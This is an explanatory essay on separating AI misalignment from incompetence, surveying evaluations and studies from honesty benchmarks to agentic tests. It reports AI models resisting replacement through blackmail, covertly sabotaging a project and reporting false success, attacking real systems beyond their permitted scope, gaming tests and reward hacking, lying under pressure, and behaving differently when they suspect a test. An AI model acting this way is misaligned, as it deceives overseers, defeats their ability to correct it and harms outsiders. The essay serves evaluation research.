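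Barnett and colleagues expect a long period when AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. During that period, they say, developers will be able to notice problems and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the fixes must also work on the first system strong enough to take over, when nobody will get a second try. Both sides should therefore want to know whether a fix that works on one model will still work on a much stronger one.

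Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Barnett and colleagues about how well training controls a system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which produced people who love ice cream even though nothing like ice cream was its "aim". Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will very probably come to condemn it too. A commenter objected that developers specify only a measure of success and a rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA, so their control is less precise than it sounds. Researchers could investigate this by training models towards a known goal and then checking what the models pursue in unfamiliar situations.

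For the premise about questioning goals, Häggström uses a picture he credits to Armstrong, in which a machine's goal is a point that may move as the machine reconsiders it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and obey the same moral truth. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible, and where a machine ended up would then depend on where it started. Researchers could give many copies of a model slightly different goals, let them reconsider those goals at length, and record which ones they end up acting on.

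## How to test for misalignment without counting it as incompetence

Suppose a company asks an AI system to audit its accounts, and the report leaves out a large loss. The system may have missed the loss, or it may have found it and left it out because cheerful reports had earned higher ratings in training. The report could be identical in both cases. More training in accounting would help if the system had missed the loss, but if it had found the loss and left it out, the training might only help it hide the loss better.

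Tom would mark both reports as errors of ability, because he thinks a system that behaves badly must lack some part of intelligence. A test marked this way can't detect misalignment, however many tasks it contains. Maya wants to know how often training produces capable systems with the wrong goals, so she has to mark wrong goals separately from errors of ability.

### Task reliability

Some AI researchers use the word "alignment" in a way that has the same effect as Tom's marking. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, call this concept task reliability. A system is aligned in this sense if it does what people want, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Aligning a system then "simply comes down to improving" how well it carries out tasks, so researchers who train a model to follow instructions, describe pictures accurately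 or make fewer false statements can all say they are aligning it.

Jha and colleagues describe this usage without recommending it, and they contrast it with two others. Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. A video site's recommendation system might maximise clicks as its designers wished and still be misaligned because it gets people addicted. Under "takeover avoidance", a system is misaligned if it steers the world towards outcomes that people don't want. These concepts can support opposite decisions. Reducing a model's false statements improves its task reliability, but someone who fears a takeover may object unless the change comes with safeguards, because a model that understands the facts better is also better able to scheme.

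Defining alignment as task reliability suits a customer who needs a correct translation and doesn't care why a bad one is bad. But Jha and colleagues also say that "intelligence", in its most minimal sense, means being able to carry out tasks effectively and reliably. Someone who uses both definitions will always find that more intelligent systems are better aligned. Tom could collect 100 papers reporting that better models are better aligned in this sense, and Maya would learn nothing from them about whether a capable system might pursue something its makers never wanted.

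### Could, and could tell

In the sense Maya needs, a model is misaligned on a task if it could tell what the user wanted and could have done it, but did something else. This test comes from an appendix of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing software.

Under the appendix's rules, an ability counts even if the model doesn't normally show it. Researchers can bring it out with a better prompt, or with a small amount of extra training that draws on what the model has already learned. They can also show that the model succeeds at another task that requires the ability. The same rules apply to the ability to tell what the user wants.

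OpenAI's researchers tested this on 158 programming problems. For 30 of them, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex a new problem, preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, though its code after the correct ones showed that it could do better. In some trials, the researchers also told it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs, but this helped only a little.

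Codex had learned to match the style of the text it was given, so it continued sloppy code with more sloppy code. This did not require any ill will toward programmers. Misalignment in this sense covers any competent pursuit of the wrong target, including a harmless-sounding one like "match the style".

There was less evidence that Codex could tell what users wanted. The researchers assumed that a little training would teach it to recognise an instruction to write correct code, but they don't report doing that training. They also considered a rival explanation, that bad code was unfamiliar input that left Codex unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to explain much, because Codex had learned from public code that contains plenty of ordinary bugs. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) makes the same distinction for a later model, stating that a system that fails through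 incompetence is not misaligned.

### One thousand tasks

Suppose engineers give a model 1,000 tasks and it fails 120 of them. They then run separate probes on each failure. In 80 cases, the probes show that the model could have done the task and could tell what the user wanted. In the other 40, it lacked at least one of these abilities. Maya and Tom would report the results like this:

| | Misaligned | Unable |
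|---|---|---|
| Could-and-could-tell test | 80 (8%) | 40 (4%) |
| Every failure counts as inability | 0 (0%) | 120 (12%) |

Suppose the next model can do everything the first one couldn't, but is otherwise the same. The failure rate Tom measures falls from 12% to 8%, and he may expect two more improvements of the same size to bring it to zero. Maya can see that the remaining 80 failures never came from a lack of ability, so there is no reason to expect more ability to remove them.

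Her 8% could be wrong in several ways, one of which is counting random slips as misalignment. A good typist who types "teh" could have typed "the" and knew that her employer wanted it, but nobody would call her disloyal. Similarly, a model that slipped at random might fail about 80 of 1,000 tasks, and the probes would show that it could do nearly all of those 80. The engineers can check for this by rerunning the failed tasks many times in their original form. If the model succeeds about 92% of the time, it was slipping. If it keeps failing in the original setting but succeeds in the probes, something about that setting is leading it to act differently.

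The probes can also miss abilities. Getting a model to show its best performance is called elicitation, and it is hardest when the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. If the model sandbags in the probes too, the engineers will count some misaligned failures among the 40. The UK's AI Security Institute tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a 2025 auditing game. Until such methods are reliable, a finding of "unable" means only that nobody has found the ability yet.

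The 880 successes need checking as well, because a model can pass by cheating. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and checks it against examples people identified by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If the engineers found that 20 of the 880 successes came from forbidden shortcuts, Maya would have to raise her misalignment rate to 10%.

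### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score at the end. A benchmark can have "alignment" in its description and still mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out how to check for this:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
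2. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighting along which the models differed most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the order is the same, 0% that the rankings are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

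MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 multi-part questions by how well people would like them, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could train a larger model, see its "alignment" score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

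The paper also explains the result by arguing that if aligning a model means satisfying people's preferences, and people prefer smarter assistants, then aligning a model includes making it smarter. This definition again treats alignment as task reliability, with voters deciding what counts as a good answer.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same thing, since a company that works hard on both could raise both scores. The paper points out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have about zero correlation with capability. But to support his statistical claim that capable models are better aligned, Tom needs a benchmark that doesn't give marks for competence, so that a model can fail it however much it knows.

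### MASK

Some of the same researchers later built a measure like this for honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty only check whether a model's answers are true. A model that knows more scores higher on these tests even if it lies just as readily. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

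It contains 1,500 examples, each about a fact that people can look up. One concerns the poverty rate in the United States in 2020, which was 11.4%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false. They also ask it about the same fact three times in a neutral way, in separate conversations, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
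2. Another language model reads the answers and works out which claim each one makes. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no settled belief on the subject.
3. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

A model that believes the rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. A model that gives the correct rate, 11.4%, when asked neutrally but writes 4% in a press release has lied. This is a simple form of the could-and-could-tell test, because the neutral answer shows that the model was able to give the correct rate.

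Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models in their main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46%. The remaining answers were evasive or came from models with no settled belief. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

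The researchers checked their automatic labels in two ways. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the program on 86.4% of them. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, once it was out of the role it had been playing, whether it had told the truth, and its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. They also found that telling Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2%. That instruction gave the model no facts about poverty rates, so at least some of its lies can't have come from ignorance. Other researchers have since used MASK to test methods of making models more honest, as in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

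The negative correlation between scale and honesty may make large models look more willing to lie than they are. MASK doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model has no settled belief, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have settled beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 50 facts out of 100 and lies about 30 of them, while a large model has beliefs about 90 and lies about 45. MASK gives the small model 70% for honesty and the large one 55%, even though the small model contradicts 60% of its beliefs and the large one 50%. A comparison of how willing models are to lie should exclude facts they have no beliefs about.

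It also matters whose wishes the model is supposed to follow. Some of MASK's prompts ask outright for disinformation, or for the next paragraph of a draft that is already false. MASK can show that a model lied in response to these prompts, but not that it disobeyed, because a model that complies does what its user intends. Most people still consider such compliance wrong, and the developers may have trained the model to refuse.

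### Why one score misleads

Someone who thinks that intelligence includes good values may want to combine capability and alignment into a single score. Suppose two models get these results:

| Model | Capability | Alignment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 85 |

If Tom calls the average "intelligence", B is the more intelligent model. But A would be better at finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's security. Anyone who used "intelligence" to decide how closely to watch each model would watch B more closely, even though A needs it more.

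The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. If capability counts for more than 75% of the score, A comes out ahead. A third model with 60 for capability and 90 for alignment would have the same average as A, although it means well but often fails, while A is highly capable but often does things nobody asked for. If A's developers raised its capability from 90 to 100 without changing its alignment, its average would rise to 80, and they could report an improvement even though the change had only made the model more dangerous.

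### When confusion looks like bad intent

Maya can also make the opposite mistake and see bad intent in a model that was only confused. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle. She was able to give the right drug and knew the doctor wanted it, so someone applying the test carelessly would conclude that she had bad intent. To judge her fairly, we need to know whether she could tell that *this bottle* held the wrong drug.

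In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether some of its models were in the nurse's position. It had given them exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access, and they attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

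Its researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see whether the models acted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It had been reckless not to check whether it had permission, but it did respond to evidence that it didn't.

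Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed pieces of the same evidence, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model that weren't working on the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but did so less often when the correct reading would have interfered with its task.

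AISI ran a similar investigation after an incident in its own tests. Mythos 5 had acted outside its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the man was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. About four pieces were enough that the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would cause harm, but it still attacked every time even with all 16.

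Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked just whether the man was real. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A direct prohibition therefore usually prevented attacks where evidence had failed to, which could help developers who can foresee what to prohibit.

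A model that gives the right answer when asked may not have it in mind while working. A tired driver who runs a red light would know, if asked, what a red light means. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The rest may be closer to the driver's case. They still count as misaligned under the Codex paper's definition, which requires only that the model be *capable* of recognizing what people want. But a developer should record them separately, because a model that never considers harm may need a different fix from one that considers it and carries on.

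### Models that suspect a test

These tests assume that models behave as they would elsewhere, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

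Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 tasks, the engineers can expect it to misbehave in eight of the other 40, so they would report a misalignment rate of 0.8%. They could notice the problem by calculating the rate separately for those 40 tasks, but 40 is a small sample, and the tasks may also differ from the rest in other ways.

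In AISI's investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and Anthropic's newer models mentioned this far more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

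Suspecting that a scenario is simulated can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes its target is a simulated person may attack because nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. This still violated its instructions, but the model might have been more careful with a real target.

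Engineers can't settle the matter just by reading what a model writes while it thinks. 凤凰网科技 also describes AISI's finding that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test could only solve problems of up to about six minutes this way. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also suspect a test without mentioning it.

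Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model than Mythos 5, reviewers connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show how the choices changed or by how much. The most important question is whether a model acts the same way whatever it suspects. Engineers could test this by giving it two versions of the same tasks, one an obvious test and the other as realistic as they can make it. If it behaves equally well in both, its suspicions are less of a worry.

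### A short procedure

Engineers who want to find misalignment without confusing it with inability could proceed as follows:

1. Before the test, write down what the model should do, what it must not do and whose wishes count.
2. Run the tasks, and collect the successes that broke the rules as well as the failures.
3. Rerun each of these cases several times in its original form to rule out random slips.
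4. Find out whether the model could have done what was wanted, using better prompts, a little extra training and related tasks.
5. Find out whether it could tell what was wanted by showing the same evidence to a fresh copy that isn't working on the task, and asking in more than one way.
6. Make the relevant facts clearer and run the task again. If the model changes course, it was probably confused. If it acknowledges the facts and carries on, count the case as misaligned.
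7. Repeat the test in a more realistic setting, and compare the runs in which the model seemed to suspect a test with those in which it didn't.
8. Report the rates of misalignment, inability and undecided cases separately, and don't average any of them with the capability score.

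## Whether misbehaviour declines as models become more capable

If Tom's causal claim is right, and greater capability improves a machine's goals, engineers who test real models should find two things:

1. Misbehaviour falls as models become more capable, even if nobody trains them to behave better.
2. When a model does misbehave, it turns out not to have understood what people wanted.

The second prediction comes from Tom's idea that real understanding brings good behaviour with it.

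People often call this kind of optimism "alignment by default", but they use the phrase for two claims. The strong claim is that capable models will behave well without any special effort. The weaker claim is that models learn so much about right and wrong from human writing that modest training is enough to make them act on it. Tom's argument depends on the strong claim. The popular essay *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* mixes the two. It argues that intelligent agents will come to see cruelty as an error and abandon it, but also concedes that Anthropic's model Claude "didn't become safe by scaling alone". Its evidence includes research on moral dilemmas and Anthropic's work on blackmail.

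### Agreement with human moral judgments

The Moral Machine experiment asked people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing somebody. The car might have to choose between two pedestrians and one passenger, or between an old man and a young one. The experiment collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) put thousands of dilemmas like these to each of 52 language models.

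They looked at nine factors, such as age, social status and the number of people at risk, and calculated how strongly each one affected the choices. This gave nine numbers for each model (m) and nine for people (h). They then measured how far apart the two sets were:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

People's preference for saving the young, for example, was about 0.5. A model that ignored age but matched people on everything else would be about 0.5 away from them.

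Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with 1 to 3 billion. But newer versions weren't reliably closer. GPT-4's distance was 0.6 to 0.8, while most of OpenAI's later GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0.

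*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. The distance between the models' judgments and people's fell in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among small models.

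This trend is in Tom's favour, but it doesn't test his first prediction. Takemoto mostly chose models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions or chat, because the raw versions often gave unusable answers. The trend can't show how size affects models without that training, and Takemoto says that fully isolating the effect of size would take controlled experiments.

Choosing as the average person would isn't quite the same as being good, either. The people in the experiment tended to save the fit over the unfit and those of high status over those of low status. A model that ignored status would match their choices less closely, but few people would call it worse.

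More importantly, the dilemmas measure moral competence (knowing what people count as right and wrong) rather than moral motivation (being moved to act on that knowledge), because a model gains nothing by answering wrongly.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a test in which a model stood to gain by misbehaving. The model played Alex, an AI that managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. From the emails it learned that the company was changing direction and would replace it that afternoon. It also learned that Kyle, the executive in charge of replacing it, was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmailing Kyle looked like the only way to stop him.

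They ran this test 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%. Successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 4) used blackmail in 86%, 87%, 65% and 79% of runs. The rate rose from 51% for Claude Opus 3 to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

These figures don't fit the first prediction, but they don't establish the opposite. A weak model might leave Kyle alone because it doesn't notice that the affair gives it leverage. The developers also trained their models differently, and the scenario ruled out the honest options that models usually preferred.

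The test results count more strongly against the second prediction. Models often acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. In one example, a model noted that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then reasoned that its main directive was to serve American interests. Models often did such things even when the researchers directly told them not to, which counts against a reply Tom could make, that the model had misread a strongly worded instruction as permission to be ruthless.

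Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test. This result alone doesn't show that Claude stopped blackmailing because it became more intelligent.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated what had made the difference. In one set of experiments, they took Claude Sonnet 4 and trained copies of it further on different material. They then tested the copies on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The average rates of misaligned behaviour were:

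| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

All the copies started with the same abilities, so intelligence can't explain why some did much better than others. The last two rows differ only in whether Claude had rewritten the sample answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

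Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in the earlier safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so it didn't prepare the model to act by itself with access to someone's email. In this unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which machines fight being switched off. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

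To test their explanation, the researchers trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, together with documents about Claude's principles. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. Heylighen expected models to pick up mostly good values from human writing. In this case, that writing seems to have given them a motive for blackmail, and developers had to add stories about better-behaved AI to counteract it.

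*Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* argues instead that only an intelligent model could have learned from the reasons. This may be partly right, since a model that can't follow an ethical argument won't learn much from reading one. Capability could therefore make good training more effective. But somebody still had to provide the training, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work at different scales.

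A score of zero is also weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model was trained on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic didn't train on the blackmail-like scenarios.

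### Failures in newer models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. In one fictional scenario, the model being tested is a research assistant on a project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The assistant has objected, and the project lead has overruled the objection.

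Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In one run, it understood what the project lead wanted but reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it. It instead planted a file of zeros, so that the job would appear to run normally but remove nothing, and then reported success. When the project lead questioned it closely, it admitted, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

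Claude models never interfered secretly, but they often changed or blocked the work without permission and told the team afterwards. Opus 4.5 did this in eight of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in two and Opus 4.8 in five, so the rate didn't fall steadily from one version to the next. Twenty runs each are too few to rank the models, and the researchers had adjusted the scenario to bring out misbehaviour in some of them.

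A second scenario supports Tom's view better. GPT-5.5 was working for a man who was closing his start-up and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. It sent investors a misleading figure, wrote a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet when he asked. It never wrote that this might be fraud. In another run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the figure. So in the first run it may have failed to see what was going on, and better judgment might have stopped it. It was also doing what its user intended, so it was misaligned only in the sense of failing to pursue what is good.

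### Gaming the score

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't want. In 2025 METR reported cases of it in realistic software tasks, mainly involving OpenAI's o3. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a comparison of five models, also found that o3 did it most, often even when told not to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it more than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer Opus 4 did it less than 3.7.

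*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) came closer to testing the first prediction directly, by comparing four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developers had made the second model by training the first to reason better, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The training problems included mathematics and programming.

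The researchers gave the models eight kinds of task that they could game. For instance, a sales assistant short of its quota could record an invalid sale. In a data-entry task, one of the source files was empty, and the scoring program checked only whether each answer had the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers tested separately, found the empty file, read the scoring program and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist instead of reporting the problem.

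In all four pairs of models, the one with extra reasoning training gamed its tasks more often. The increases ranged from 32% to 170%, and a 170% increase would take a rate from 10% to 27%. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort also gamed more at high effort, although the margins of error overlapped for three of them.

This counts against the first prediction, since training that improved the models' reasoning also made their conduct worse. It doesn't prove that intelligence itself caused this. Some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Gaming also rose by an average of 301% in the programming tasks but only 43% in the others, which suggests that the training may have rewarded particular tricks. A different way of making models more capable might not have this effect.

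### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) kept the model the same and changed its surroundings. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a session with an AI model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

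When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier work, and 94% of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" also cheated. The model was equally intelligent in both settings and was given the same rule.

Tom could reply that the agents had misunderstood the rule, and may have taken the label to mean that the people in charge didn't mind. Some evidence supports this. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. In one small open model, the internal activity of agents who saw an accepted cheat was about halfway between that of agents working alone and that of agents with explicit permission to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates also greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and two after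 a second.

But misunderstanding can't easily explain all of the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the result still cheated. They could tell what was wanted from both a written rule and a rejection.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, did not cheat in any of the 84 trials in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. This result from late 2026 is encouraging, as is the model's clean record in AISI's simulated exercises, and it is what Tom would expect if he looked only at the newest Claude models. But Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than the OpenAI models, and cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Which company's model looks better may therefore depend on the version and the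 test.

### Training that makes a model worse

If intelligence kept a model aligned, it should be hard to make the model misaligned without also making it less intelligent. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans.

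*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises comparisons in which neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect. So the models weren't just reacting to flawed code. One plausible explanation is that a malicious assistant would give users dangerous code without warning, and the models learned to act like that assistant in general.

This misalignment can also pass from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers used the same insecure code to make GPT-4.1 misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned.

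These experiments support part of what Mitchell and Heylighen believe. A model's values seem to be connected, so changing one kind of behaviour changes many others. But these connected values can be bad as well as good. Training a model to give thoughtful advice made it less likely to blackmail people, while training another to write unsafe code made it hostile to humanity.

### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

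Capable models might also fail without pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to distinguish models that consistently do the wrong thing from models that are a "hot mess" and do something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. For example, suppose a controller is meant to keep 100 litres of water in a tank. If it always leaves 110 litres, its average squared error is 100, all of it from bias. If it leaves 90 litres half the time and 110 the other half, its average squared error is also 100, but all of it is from variance. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's error-incoherence, which is 0% for the first controller and 100% for the second.

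Hägele and colleagues had models answer science and general-knowledge questions, fix software and respond to questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, they made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

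Higher incoherence, meaning that variance makes up a larger share of a model's error, would reassure someone worried about a paperclip machine that pursues one goal consistently. But it doesn't mean that the model has become more erratic. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 30, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though the model has improved in both respects.

The measure also isn't designed to detect wrong goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias, but it may only have a false belief about chemistry. The formula can also make deliberate blackmail look incoherent. If 1 stands for blackmail and 0 for leaving Kyle alone, Opus 3's blackmail rate of 51% gives a bias² of 0.26 and a variance of 0.25. Nearly half of its error then counts as incoherent, even if it planned every threat with care. For any yes-or-no act like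 this, incoherence is 100% minus the rate of misbehaviour, so a model that rarely misbehaves will always get a high incoherence score.

Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks were well specified. But they expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake will dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Reward hacking is a mistake of this sort, and many tasks that developers care about are hard to score properly.

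### Separating capability from training

The biggest difficulty in judging Tom's first prediction is that developers change capability and safety training at the same time. Here is a made-up example of how often four models might misbehave:

| | Old safety training | New safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 50% | 10% |
| More capable model | 70% | 2% |

A company releases a less capable model with the old training, and a year later it releases a more capable one with new training. The public sees misbehaviour fall from 50% to 2%, and Tom attributes this to intelligence. But the more capable model would have behaved worse than the less capable one under the old training, and it behaves better under the new training, perhaps because it understands the lessons more fully. Nobody can work this out from the two released models, because they differ in both capability and training.

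The existing studies each cover part of the table. Takemoto compared models of different sizes without controlling how their developers had trained them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, and Kutasov and colleagues compared copies of one model after different kinds of safety training. An experiment that varied both would look like this:

1. Take raw models of at least four sizes that learned from the same text. They should come from one family, so that little differs except their size.
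2. Make several versions of each. One learns only to follow instructions, with no lessons about right and wrong. Others also get a small, medium or large amount of the same safety training. In a secure laboratory, another version gets training towards a harmful goal.
3. Measure every version's abilities, to make sure that the safety training hasn't made some of them less capable.
4. Put them in tempting situations that don't appear in any of their training, and run each situation many times. Use the could-and-could-tell test to separate misbehaviour from inability.
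5. Repeat the training several times with different random starting points, in case one run is a fluke.

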